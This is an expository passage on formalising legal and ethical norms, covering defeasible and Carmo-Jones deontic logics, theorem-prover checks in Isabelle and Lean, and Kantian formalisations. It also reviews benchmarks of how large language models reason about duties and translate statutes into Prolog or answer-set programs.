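Researchers have also used defeasible deontic logic to control reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. An agent's learned strategy need not contain any explicit norms. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues designed a "normative supervisor" that identifies for a trained agent the norms that apply in its current situation. They chose defeasible deontic logic because it is simple and quick to compute, can handle exceptions, and is easy to adapt when the norms change.

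The supervisor works inside the agent's control loop. It records events and uses a theorem prover to check the agent's behaviour against a separate list of norms. The agent otherwise follows the strategy it has already learned. The developers tested the supervisor successfully on several variations of Pac-Man with different "ethical" constraints. These tests show that a prover can guide an agent while it acts, but a game has far fewer and clearer facts than a data-protection case.

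Checking actions only as they arise can also let an agent choose a permitted action that leaves it with only forbidden actions later. To avoid this, the agent has to take the norms into account while learning or planning. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) train agents to minimise penalties for violations. Their case studies include exceptions, duties that arise after a violation, and duties with time limits. Somebody still has to set the penalties, just as somebody has to rank the rules for the supervisor.

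### Where rankings come from and what happens in a tie

The three legal priority rules can conflict, for example when the data regulation comes from a higher authority but the tax statute is more recent. If a programmer enters a separate ranking for each priority rule, each norm is superior to the other. In the logic that Governatori and colleagues describe, each norm can then defeat the other, and the program derives both a duty to erase the record and a duty not to. Their consistency proof excludes this case because it requires a ranking without cycles. The programmer therefore has to decide which priority rule comes first, and the program should check for cycles whenever someone adds a norm.

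A strict ranking can also be too rigid when outcomes are uncertain. If one norm always takes precedence, an agent will give up everything else to make a violation of that norm very slightly less likely. Weighting the norms avoids this, but someone has to specify how much each violation matters.

Parent's semantics has no priorities beyond specificity. Parent leaves other priorities to future work and says that a key problem is how to relate them to the ranking of ideal situations. Combining different kinds of conflict is also difficult in general. Van Berkel and Straßer (2025), in *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts*, observe that most systems do not model how exceptions, violated duties and dilemmas interact. Their logic represents conflicts between norms as arguments that attack one another.

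If nothing ranks two conflicting norms, the systems give different answers. For a firm with a duty to erase a record and an equally strong duty to keep it, they give these results:

| System | Result of a tie |
|---|---|
| Defeasible deontic logic | neither duty |
| Parent's semantics | both duties |
| Weighted norms | two equally good decisions, each violating one norm |

A tie between two conflicting duties can be dangerous in defeasible deontic logic, because the program treats both duties as refuted. Suppose another rule says that if the firm has no duty to keep a record, it must destroy the backup. The tie satisfies this condition, so the program derives a duty to destroy the backup before anyone has settled whether the firm must keep the record. A builder should therefore have the program distinguish a duty that no rule supports from one that failed only because of an unresolved tie,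 and refer ties to a person before any other rule relies on them.

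## Checking a formalisation with a theorem prover

Many of the faults described so far appear only when someone asks the right question, such as what a firm must do after a violation. A builder can use a theorem prover to ask such questions before any other software acts on the answers. Most provers have no built-in rules for obligation, so the builder first has to translate the deontic logic into a logic the prover supports.

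### Translating duties into statements about sets

Higher-order logic (HOL) can express statements about sets and functions as well as individual objects. This suits deontic logic, because a sentence such as "the firm erases the record" corresponds to the set of situations in which it is true. A shallow semantical embedding replaces each symbol of the deontic logic with its definition in terms of such sets. For standard deontic logic, O(A) becomes the statement that A is true in every acceptable situation, and an axiom guarantees that at least one such situation exists.

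In 2018, Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent translated the Carmo-Jones logic this way in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*. In that logic, the function ob maps each context to the propositions that are obligatory in it.

| Deontic statement | Translation |
|---|---|
| not A | the situations outside A |
| A or B | the situations in A, in B or in both |
| A is settled | every situation that is still open lies in A |
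| O(A given B) | A is on the list that ob gives for B |
| A is an actual duty | A is on the list for the open situations, and at least one of these lies outside A |
| a formula is valid | it is true in every situation |

"Faithful" means that the translation is sound and complete. Soundness means that anything a prover derives from the translated conditions is valid in the original logic, and completeness means that every valid formula has a translation that follows from those conditions. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent proved both properties by matching each model of the Carmo-Jones logic with a model of HOL in which the same formulas are true. Faithfulness does not make a logic suitable for reasoning about duties, because a faithful translation explodes if the original logic does.

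### Proofs and countermodels

The translation runs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks definitions and proofs written by people). Two of its tools do most of the searching. Sledgehammer looks for a proof by sending a question to several external provers. Nitpick looks for a small model, which is a complete description of some situations and of what is obligatory in each context.

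A builder needs to search for both proofs and models. If the provers find no proof of a duty, the duty may not follow from the norms, or the provers may have run out of time. A model in which all the norms are true but the duty is false shows that it does not follow. Likewise, a set of norms may be consistent even if Nitpick finds no model of it, so the builder should also use the provers to try to derive a contradiction. If both searches fail, the question remains open.

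Sometimes the external provers find a proof that Isabelle's own, weaker provers cannot reconstruct. This happened in 2018 with the weak form of aggregation. The file marks that lemma "sorry", which makes Isabelle accept it without a checked proof, and a later lemma in the file relies on it. A builder who reuses such a file should search it for "sorry".

### The order of checks

Benzmüller and Parent used most of the checks below in their experiments with data-protection norms. They wrote the norms with one symbol for obligation and imported its definition from a separate file, so they could change the logic by editing one line. With standard deontic logic, Nitpick found no model of the norms, and four provers derived a contradiction. With the Carmo-Jones logic, Nitpick found a model, and the provers could not derive a contradiction. Nitpick also found a countermodel showing that the duty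 to keep the data does not follow from the norms.

Every duty in the second run was unconditional, however. Benzmüller and Parent never asked what was obligatory given unlawful processing. A fuller procedure has four steps:

1. Check consistency. Ask for a model of the norms and facts, and ask the provers for a contradiction. Inspect the model too, because it may contain too few situations for anyone to violate a norm.
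2. Add an unrelated act, such as painting the lobby, and ask about each result on the forbidden list, including "O(paint) or O(not paint)".
3. Ask whether each intended duty follows, and whether its opposite does.
4. For each duty, take its violation as given and repeat steps 2 and 3 in that context. State beforehand that the violation is compatible both with the unrelated act and with its omission.

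The order matters because everything follows from a contradiction, so the later results are uninformative if the first check fails. After a deontic explosion, every intended duty also follows, and a builder who started with step 3 might mistake this for success.

For the Carmo-Jones logic, step 4 should also ask about actual duties, with the violation entered as settled and the unrelated act still open.

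### What the 2018 conditions imply

*Faithful Semantical Embedding* describes the Carmo-Jones logic as immune to the well-known contrary-to-duty paradoxes. But the conditions it lists for ob are 5(a), 5(b), the weak form of 5(c), 5(d) and 5(e). The conflict Kjos-Hanssen published a year earlier requires only 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e), and adding 5(a) produces full conditional explosion. The theorem therefore applies to this implementation.

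The Isabelle file comes close to proving that Maria must dance after breaking her promise. One of its test lemmas, C_4, shows that a duty in one context also holds in any narrower context where someone can still fulfil it. Another, obs_II_4_2_2, shows that a duty to do A in one context implies an unconditional duty of the form "if the context holds, then do A". These lemmas are the main steps of the proof, and the rest follows from condition 5(b). Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent checked the lemmas separately and didn't combine them.

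The fault affects a user who enters an unconditional duty, such as the duty to process data lawfully, and then asks what is obligatory given that it is violated. Once the violation is settled, painting the lobby and leaving it unpainted both become actual duties, as long as both options are still open. Kjos-Hanssen's 2026 version of the theorem extends this to a duty that holds only in some context and is violated in that context.

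Questions about unconditional duties don't expose the fault, because for those the same reasoning leads only to Ross's paradox.

The printed conditions date from March 2018, but the theorem still applies to any later copy of the file that contains the axioms ax_5b, ax_5d and ax_5e. Deleting 5(d) blocks the proof, but if 5(f) is also added, as Carmo and Jones did in 2022, the faulty conclusion about exam grades follows. Deleting 5(e) instead requires a further change, because the file's short definition of O(A|B) matches Carmo and Jones's longer one only if 5(e) holds.

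Other projects have moved away from these conditions. Kjos-Hanssen's web page *Deontic independence challenge* mentions Jake Fennick's master's project to implement the 2017 follow-up paper in Isabelle. In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2023) embed a different logic, Åqvist's system E, which ranks situations from better to worse. They use the embedding partly to check automatically which properties of the ranking correspond to which principles about obligation.

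### A Kantian system built on the Carmo-Jones logic

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) adds about a hundred lines to Benzmüller and colleagues' Isabelle library to automate part of Kant's ethics. Kant's Formula of Universal Law permits people to act only on principles they could will everyone to act on. Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading, on which a principle fails if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone adopted it. For instance, if everyone who needed money made false promises to repay loans, nobody would lend, and false promises would no longer bring in money.

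Singh represents such a principle, or maxim, as a combination of circumstances, an act and a goal. An agent wills a maxim if the agent performs the act whenever the circumstances hold. A maxim is universalisable when it would still be effective if everyone willed it. The added axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim that is not universalisable.

With this axiom, the system proves that lying is prohibited and that joking is permissible. It also permits lying to a murderer who asks where the intended victim is while hiding the reason for asking. Singh compared three systems on eight tests drawn from moral intuition and the philosophical literature. The base logic alone passed none, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two, and Singh's system passed all eight. The tests include whether obligations can contradict each other and whether the system can prohibit natural acts such as murder,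 but none covers what is obligatory after a violation.

Singh also used Nitpick to show that the enlarged logic is consistent. Nitpick found a model with two people but only one situation. Any duty that holds in that situation must be fulfilled there, so the model contains no violations to which conditional explosion could apply.

A search for a model of the base logic can return one in which everything possible is obligatory in every context. Asking for a larger model doesn't prevent this, because such a model satisfies all the conditions printed in 2018 however many situations it contains. To exclude it, the builder has to add a statement that something is not a duty, for example that a firm need not paint its lobby given unlawful processing. No model will then satisfy the 2018 conditions if the norms require lawful processing and painting the lobby is compatible with the violation.

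Singh's paper does not reprint the conditions on ob. If the library still had the 2018 conditions, the enlarged logic has the same fault, because adding an axiom never removes a theorem. The verdict on lying does not depend on that fault, though, since the printed proof cites none of the conditions on ob.

That proof has a different problem. It also doesn't cite the assumption that the maxim is a lie, or the assumption that people stop believing a statement when everyone lies about it. The reason lies in the definition of a well-formed maxim:

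1. Singh wants to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, because the axiom is inconsistent if it covers them.
2. The definition therefore says that in every situation, "if the circumstances hold, the agent performs the act" is false, and likewise for the goal.
3. The ordinary "if … then" is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So the circumstances of a well-formed maxim hold in every situation, and the agent never performs the act.
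4. Such an agent does not will the maxim, so it is false that everyone wills it.
5. The statement "if everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective" is then trivially true, so the maxim counts as not universalisable.
6. By the axiom, the maxim is prohibited.

This argument works for any well-formed maxim, including one about telling a stranger the correct time. It shows that the proof gives no reason specific to lying, though it doesn't show that lying is permissible. The result about joking is also in doubt. Its assumptions include that the maxim is well formed, so they imply that joking is prohibited. If "permissible" has its usual meaning of "not prohibited", the assumptions contradict each other.

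To match the stated aim, the definition should say "in some situation" instead of "in every situation". The consistency check couldn't reveal the mistake, because a logic that prohibits every well-formed maxim can be consistent. Three of Singh's eight tests check whether the system can prohibit certain kinds of act, and a system that prohibits everything passes those. Applying the second check in the procedure above to a harmless maxim would have exposed the mistake, as would reading the list of premises that Isabelle prints with each proof.

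### A Kantian logic with its own rules

In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) formalises the same principle without the Carmo-Jones logic. Olson's system is a modal logic with its own rules for actions, causes and what agents will. It has no function ob and no conditional obligations, so the theorem about conditional explosion does not apply to it.

A maxim here consists of an act or omission and a purpose. To test one, the program assumes that the agent wills both the maxim and a world where everyone with that purpose acts the same way. The maxim is permissible exactly when no contradiction follows. In one example, Karli wants to get travel money by falsely promising to repay Jan. In a world where everyone does this, nobody believes such promises, so Karli wills both that the promise brings in money and that it doesn't. Olson gives similar proofs against murdering a rival for a job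 and against never helping anyone.

Olson writes out these proofs in the text and does not report checking them with a prover. A prover could confirm that a maxim is impermissible by finding the contradiction. Permission is harder to confirm because it requires that no contradiction exists, and in logics with "all" and "some" no program can decide this in every case. Countermodels could settle some cases, but they require an account of what the formulas mean in a model, which Olson leaves largely to future work.

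The check for irrelevant duties reveals a problem in this system too. Suppose, as a background fact, that neither painting the front door nor leaving it unpainted will bring Karli travel money.

1. Karli considers painting the door in order to get travel money. By Olson's rules, willing this maxim includes willing that painting causes Karli to have the money.
2. An agent who wills something also wills whatever it entails given the background facts. So Karli also wills that painting does not cause this.
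3. These two contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible. The same argument makes it impermissible to leave the door unpainted for that purpose.
4. Olson defines an act as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. So painting the door for travel money is obligatory, and so is leaving it unpainted.

The same holds for any act that makes no difference to the purpose, given the background facts. The contradiction in line 3 comes from choosing a useless means, not from everyone else doing the same. One repair would be to test only maxims whose act serves the purpose in the agent's own world.

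### From a 1996 script to computer-checked proofs

The Isabelle experiments test particular norms. Kjos-Hanssen used another proof assistant, Lean, to verify general results about the Carmo-Jones conditions, including every mathematical claim in the 2026 paper. The documentation of those proofs includes the theorem about conditional explosion. A verified proof shows that the theorem follows from the conditions as entered in Lean, but people still have to check that these match the conditions in Carmo and Jones's papers.

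Each of the seven conditions can hold or fail, which gives 128 combinations. *Deontic independence challenge* poses the open problem of which ones can occur, and it lists an answer for only 13.

The anomaly about exam grades began with a much simpler program, a script for the mathematics system Maple that Kjos-Hanssen printed in the appendix to the 1996 term paper. The script searches for a function ob for the example of the dog, the sign and the fence. It starts with no duties, enters the norms, and then repeatedly adds whatever 5(b), the strong form of 5(c) and, if the user chooses, 5(e) require. When there is nothing left to add, it rejects the result if something impossible has become obligatory, and otherwise prints every duty in every context.

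The run in the appendix leaves out 5(e) and uses four situations, which give 16 contexts. The only contexts without duties are the impossible one and the one with a dog but neither a sign nor a fence. In that second context, the owner has broken every norm and has no options left.

A complete printout can show a mistake that nobody thought to test for, whereas a prover checks only the statements it is given. Complete printouts suit only small examples, since ten situations already give 1,024 contexts with up to 1,024 obligatory propositions each. But Kjos-Hanssen found the main argument for the anomaly by analysing output from this script.

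## Using language models to read and apply norms

The provers and solvers described so far work on formulas that somebody has to write. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, report anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of law a day. A large language model, which learns to produce text by training on vast amounts of it, could read the norms and facts in ordinary language and state directly what someone ought to do. It could instead translate them into a formal language and leave the reasoning to a solver. The solver reasons reliably, but its conclusions may be wrong if the model's translation is wrong.

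### Judging single inferences

In October 2025, *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested whether models recognise valid inferences about duties. Its benchmark has eleven patterns with one premise, such as "A is obligatory, so A is permitted", and eight syllogisms that apply a rule to a case. Most patterns appear with sentences that fit common sense, sentences that contradict it, and sentences with made-up words such as "flibbertigibbet". The one-premise patterns account for 640 problems and the syllogisms for 480.

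The table shows how often, as a percentage, five models gave the expected answer on nine of the eleven patterns when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Inference | Expected answer | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not obligatory, so permitted not to | valid | 97 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 93 |
| permitted not to, so not obligatory | valid | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 77 |
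| not permitted, so obligatory not to | valid | 72 | 77 | 85 | 93 | 67 |
| obligatory, so permitted | valid | 57 | 38 | 82 | 38 | 68 |
| not permitted, so not obligatory | valid | 100 | 82 | 100 | 87 | 93 |
| not obligatory, so not permitted | invalid | 100 | 100 | 100 | 55 | 100 |
| permitted not to, so obligatory not to | invalid | 100 | 100 | 70 | 47 | 67 |
| permitted, so obligatory | invalid | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
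| obligatory, so obligatory to do it or something else (Ross) | invalid | 40 | 50 | 10 | 53 | 68 |

The poor results on "obligatory, so permitted" partly reflect the wording, because some problems express permission as "you can choose to". When told that people must look after their health, GPT-4o declined to conclude that they can choose to do so, and many people would decline too. But GPT-4o always accepted the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory", so a program could get inconsistent answers by asking the same question in two forms. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help, and it lowered GPT-4o's score on "not permitted, so obligatory not to" from 72% to 32%.

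For the patterns with "or", the benchmark's expected answers follow human intuition rather than standard deontic logic. They treat free choice as valid, but Ross's inference and the step from "You may eat cake" to "You may eat cake or cookies" as invalid. The models' answers mostly matched intuition on free choice, but often matched standard deontic logic on the other two. GPT-4o, for example, answered that "You must pay your taxes or evade them" follows from "You must pay your taxes". The model was asked only whether the conclusion follows, so this answer is correct by standard deontic logic. A low score on Ross's inference therefore shows that the model's answers and the benchmark's follow different standards.

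A model that accepts all of these steps is more worrying because, as shown earlier, free choice and the weakening of permissions together turn one permission into permission to do anything. Llama 3.3 70B seems to have accepted both steps in every problem when given no worked examples. (The detailed results show the reverse, but they contradict the paper's text and one of its printed examples, so the two columns are probably swapped.) The benchmark tests one step at a time, so we don't know whether the model would chain them and conclude that a firm that may keep a record may also sell it.

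With one worked example for each pattern, GPT-4o's overall score on the one-premise problems rose from 84% to 97%. But one of those examples was Ross's letter with the expected answer, which probably explains why GPT-4o's score on that pattern rose to 100%.

On the syllogisms, GPT-4o scored 78% without examples and 92% with them. It easily applied a rule to a matching case but had more trouble with negation. In one invalid argument, the premises are that anyone who wants to drive must have a licence and that you don't want to drive, and the conclusion is that you have no duty to have a licence. This doesn't follow, because another norm might still require one. A compliance program that reasoned this way would clear a firm of a duty because one of several grounds for it was missing.

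### Finding the cases that could break a rule

An auditor often has to decide which files to inspect before knowing whether anyone has broken a rule. Wason's selection task, a classic psychology experiment, poses this problem with four cards. Suppose the rule is "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". One side of each card shows whether blood was spilled, and the other shows whether the nurse wore gloves. The visible sides read "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves". The right choice is to turn over "blood" and "no gloves", since only these could reveal a violation. Fewer than 10% of people choose correctly when the rule is about arbitrary letters and numbers, but people do much better when the rule is a norm.

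*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 80 problems with norms and 80 with arbitrary rules. In these results from March 2026, every model did better on the norms, by 5 to 41 percentage points depending on the model and prompt. Three of the four reasoning models, all except gpt-oss-20b, scored between 97.5% and 100% on the norms, while the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 17.5% without examples. The norms also describe more familiar situations than the arbitrary rules do, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from words such as "must".

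The errors fit matching bias, the tendency to choose the cards that a rule mentions and overlook the word "not". When the second half of a norm was negative, as in a prohibition, gpt-oss-20b chose the card that could expose the forbidden act in 92.5% of cases. When the second half was positive, it chose the card showing that someone hadn't done the required act in only 47.5%. Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell similarly, from 100% to 47.5%. An audit tool built on either model would be more likely to miss omissions than forbidden acts. The other three reasoning models chose the right card every time in both cases.

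### How the word "must" affects the answer

A model that reads a contract also has to recognise which sentences state duties. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences that state no duty, and asked models whether the result was "deontic". GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences and 98% of the altered ones as deontic. The added words also influenced people, but less. On a 0-to-5 scale of how clearly a sentence stated an obligation, people's average rating rose from 1.9 to 3.3, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.1 to 4.9.

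Part of the effect comes from the question, since a sentence with "must" is grammatically deontic even if it only gives advice. When asked whether a sentence demanded compliance in all cases, GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the added words, but some other models still answered yes for many. Giving the models four labelled examples and asking for reasons also reduced the share of altered everyday sentences labelled as duties, from 88% to 28% across six models, while the share for sentences about real duties stayed at 95%.

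The opposite error, missing a real duty, may matter more for legal texts. GPT-4o recognised only 6% of the sentences that described real duties without any of these words. Some of these sentences were hard to classify, such as a father's statement that he updates his children's emergency contact details at school. But contracts also state duties in this form, as in "The supplier notifies the customer within two days", and a tool that relied on "must" could miss such a duty.

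### Whether models derive arbitrary duties from a conflict

No published study seems to give a language model two conflicting norms and test whether it derives an unrelated duty. The closest test with duties is a set of 110 scenarios by Park and colleagues in which someone can't fulfil an obligation. The models had to say whether the person must still comply, and adding "must" or a similar word made little difference. The questions concerned only the original obligation, so they could not reveal deontic explosion.

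Other studies use contradictory information that isn't about duties. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (August 2025) reported that Claude models scored above 80% on such problems, while versions of GPT-4 ranged from below chance to 100%. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026) gives models inconsistent premises and counts "Indeterminate" as the correct answer, although in classical logic every statement follows from such premises. The prompt has no instruction to use this label when premises conflict, so an answer marked wrong may only reflect a different interpretation of the label.

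A test for deontic explosion would face the same difficulty. Suppose a tester tells a model that a firm has a duty to erase a record and a duty not to erase it, then asks whether a duty to paint the lobby "follows". A model that applies standard deontic logic could correctly say yes. It would be better to ask what the firm must do about the lobby, with separate questions about painting it and leaving it unpainted. The tester should also include an unconflicted duty, such as filing accounts, because otherwise a model that answers no to everything would pass.

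### Applying statutes with and without a solver

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, April 2026) compares direct answers with translation into programs on longer legal texts. The benchmark has 6,232 tasks about US federal tax, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals, with more than 5,000 on housing. Each task provides the rules, the facts of a case and a question that asks for an amount of money or a choice between two answers. The model can answer directly or write a program in Prolog, a language in which programs consist of facts and if-then rules. A Prolog solver then runs the program.

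The published scores cover "hard" subsets of 28 to 80 tasks. According to the paper's summary, the best results were 44.4% on tax amounts and a macro-F1 of 46.6 on housing. Macro-F1 averages performance on the "yes" and "no" cases, and 100 is perfect. The detailed results show slightly higher scores, 45.8% for GPT-5.2-Codex on tax amounts and 46.8 for GPT-5.1 on housing.

Whether Prolog helped depended on the task and the model, as the scores for two models show. The first two rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the others give macro-F1.

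| Hard subset | GPT-5.1, direct | GPT-5.1, Prolog | GPT-5.1, Prolog with examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Prolog | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Prolog with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| Baggage fees | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |
| Claims about tax | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Immigration appeals | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 | 7.2 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
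| Housing | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 | 32.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |

These comparisons are uncertain. With only 35 hard tasks on tax amounts, the 95% interval around the score of 44.4% extends about 16 points either way. The selection of tasks may also put Prolog at a disadvantage. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, each attempted every task twice in Prolog, and a task could enter the hard subset only if at least one of those six attempts failed. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how reliable either method is on ordinary cases.

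Many of the faulty Prolog programs ran without an error message and gave a wrong answer, which is harder for a user to notice than a program that fails to run. Dou and colleagues examined the hard cases that three OpenAI models never solved. In the housing cases, more than 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. For tax amounts, the most common error was entering a fact of the case wrongly, such as someone's filing status, and for baggage fees it was arithmetic. Direct answers were wrong more often than the Prolog programs, though fewer of them were unusable.

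In a June follow-up, *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) helped models find the right rule by putting the statute in a file and letting them search it with command-line tools. They used the same hard subsets except housing, and did not require Prolog. GPT-5.2's score on tax amounts rose from 30% to 60%. The open model Qwen3.5-397B scored highest, rising from 52.8% without the tools to 77.1% with them. But the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%. Open models using the same search software ran out of time in about a quarter of all trials, so the ten-minute limit may explain some of the losses.

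The two papers also report different results for models without tools. Answering directly, GPT-5.1 scored 15.9% on the hard tax amounts in the April paper and 54.3% in the June paper. That gap is larger than most of the gains from Prolog or searching the statute, so anyone choosing a method would do well to test it with their own model and settings. Neither paper covers models released in the second half of 2026, which would probably score higher.

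### Norms as constraints on an answer set

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) uses answer set programming instead of Prolog as the target for translation. A solver looks for answer sets, which are consistent collections of statements that satisfy all the rules. Each answer set describes a possible situation. The language has two kinds of negation. One means that the program can prove a statement false, and the other means only that it can't prove the statement true.

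An obligation becomes a constraint that rejects every answer set without the required act, but the constraint doesn't make the act happen. A programmer can attach a named condition that switches the constraint off. In Chisholm's puzzle, this leaves two acceptable situations. Either the man goes and tells his neighbours, or he stays at home and doesn't tell them. If the program includes the fact that he is staying at home, only the second remains, and there is no contradiction.

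Gupta and colleagues use the same method for the guest with asparagus, where the asparagus switches off the ban on eating with one's fingers. The method treats violations and exceptions alike, so the programmer should label the two kinds of condition differently if the program has to report violations.

With this method, whoever translates the norms, whether a person or a language model, has to notice conflicts in advance. If one constraint requires the firm to erase a record and another requires it not to, and neither has an exception, no answer set satisfies both. A program that treats an act as obligatory when it occurs in every answer set would then treat every act as obligatory, just as standard deontic logic does when no situation is acceptable. Gupta and colleagues avoid this in Sartre's case by making each of the student's two duties an exception to the other. The solver then finds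 one answer set in which the student joins the Free French and one in which he stays with his mother.

### A correct derivation from a wrong translation

Suppose that a firm must erase a record it has processed unlawfully, unless the customer asks the firm to keep it or a court orders its preservation. An answer-set program could express this in three lines:

```
:- unlawful, not erase, not exempt.
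exempt :- customer_request.
exempt :- court_order.
```

The first line rejects any situation in which the processing was unlawful, the firm doesn't erase the record, and no exemption applies. The other two lines state the exemptions. In this notation a comma means "and", so the "or" in the law needs two separate rules. A model might mistakenly combine them:

```
exempt :- customer_request, court_order.
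```

Now suppose that a court has ordered the firm to preserve the record, but the customer has asked for nothing.

1. The facts are that the processing was unlawful and that there is a court order.
2. The program can't show that the firm is exempt, because the combined rule also requires a request from the customer.
3. The constraint therefore rejects every situation in which the firm doesn't erase the record.
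4. The firm has a duty to erase the record that the court ordered it to preserve.

The solver worked correctly. The rules are consistent and none of them concerns painting the lobby, so the program would pass the machine checks for contradictions and unrelated duties. A tester has to try each exemption separately to find the error.

Horner and colleagues found this kind of error when they used language models to translate parts of an Australian telecommunications code into defeasible deontic logic. Some translations joined conditions with "and" where the code had "or". Others mistranslated a provision that forbids a supplier to close a complaint unless the consumer consents or the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. One turned the permission to close a complaint into a duty, so that the supplier had to close it as soon as the consumer consented. That error occurred with an early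 prompt but not with later ones.

Another translation listed the exceptions but left out the general prohibition, so the program would never report that a supplier had closed a complaint too early. A third applied the prohibition only if the consumer had not consented and the supplier had not complied with any of the other clauses. Horner and colleagues call these extra conditions unnecessary, because the exceptions already override the prohibition. The conditions can also do harm, because in defeasible deontic logic a program has to establish a negative condition before it can apply the rule. If the file doesn't record whether the consumer consented, the prohibition doesn't take effect.

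Horner and colleagues consider the agreement between the models' translations and those of experts promising, but the models sometimes translated the same passage differently, even with settings meant to make their output repeatable. A firm should therefore have a person check one translation and then reuse it. If the firm generated a new translation for each case, it could apply a different version of the law to each customer.
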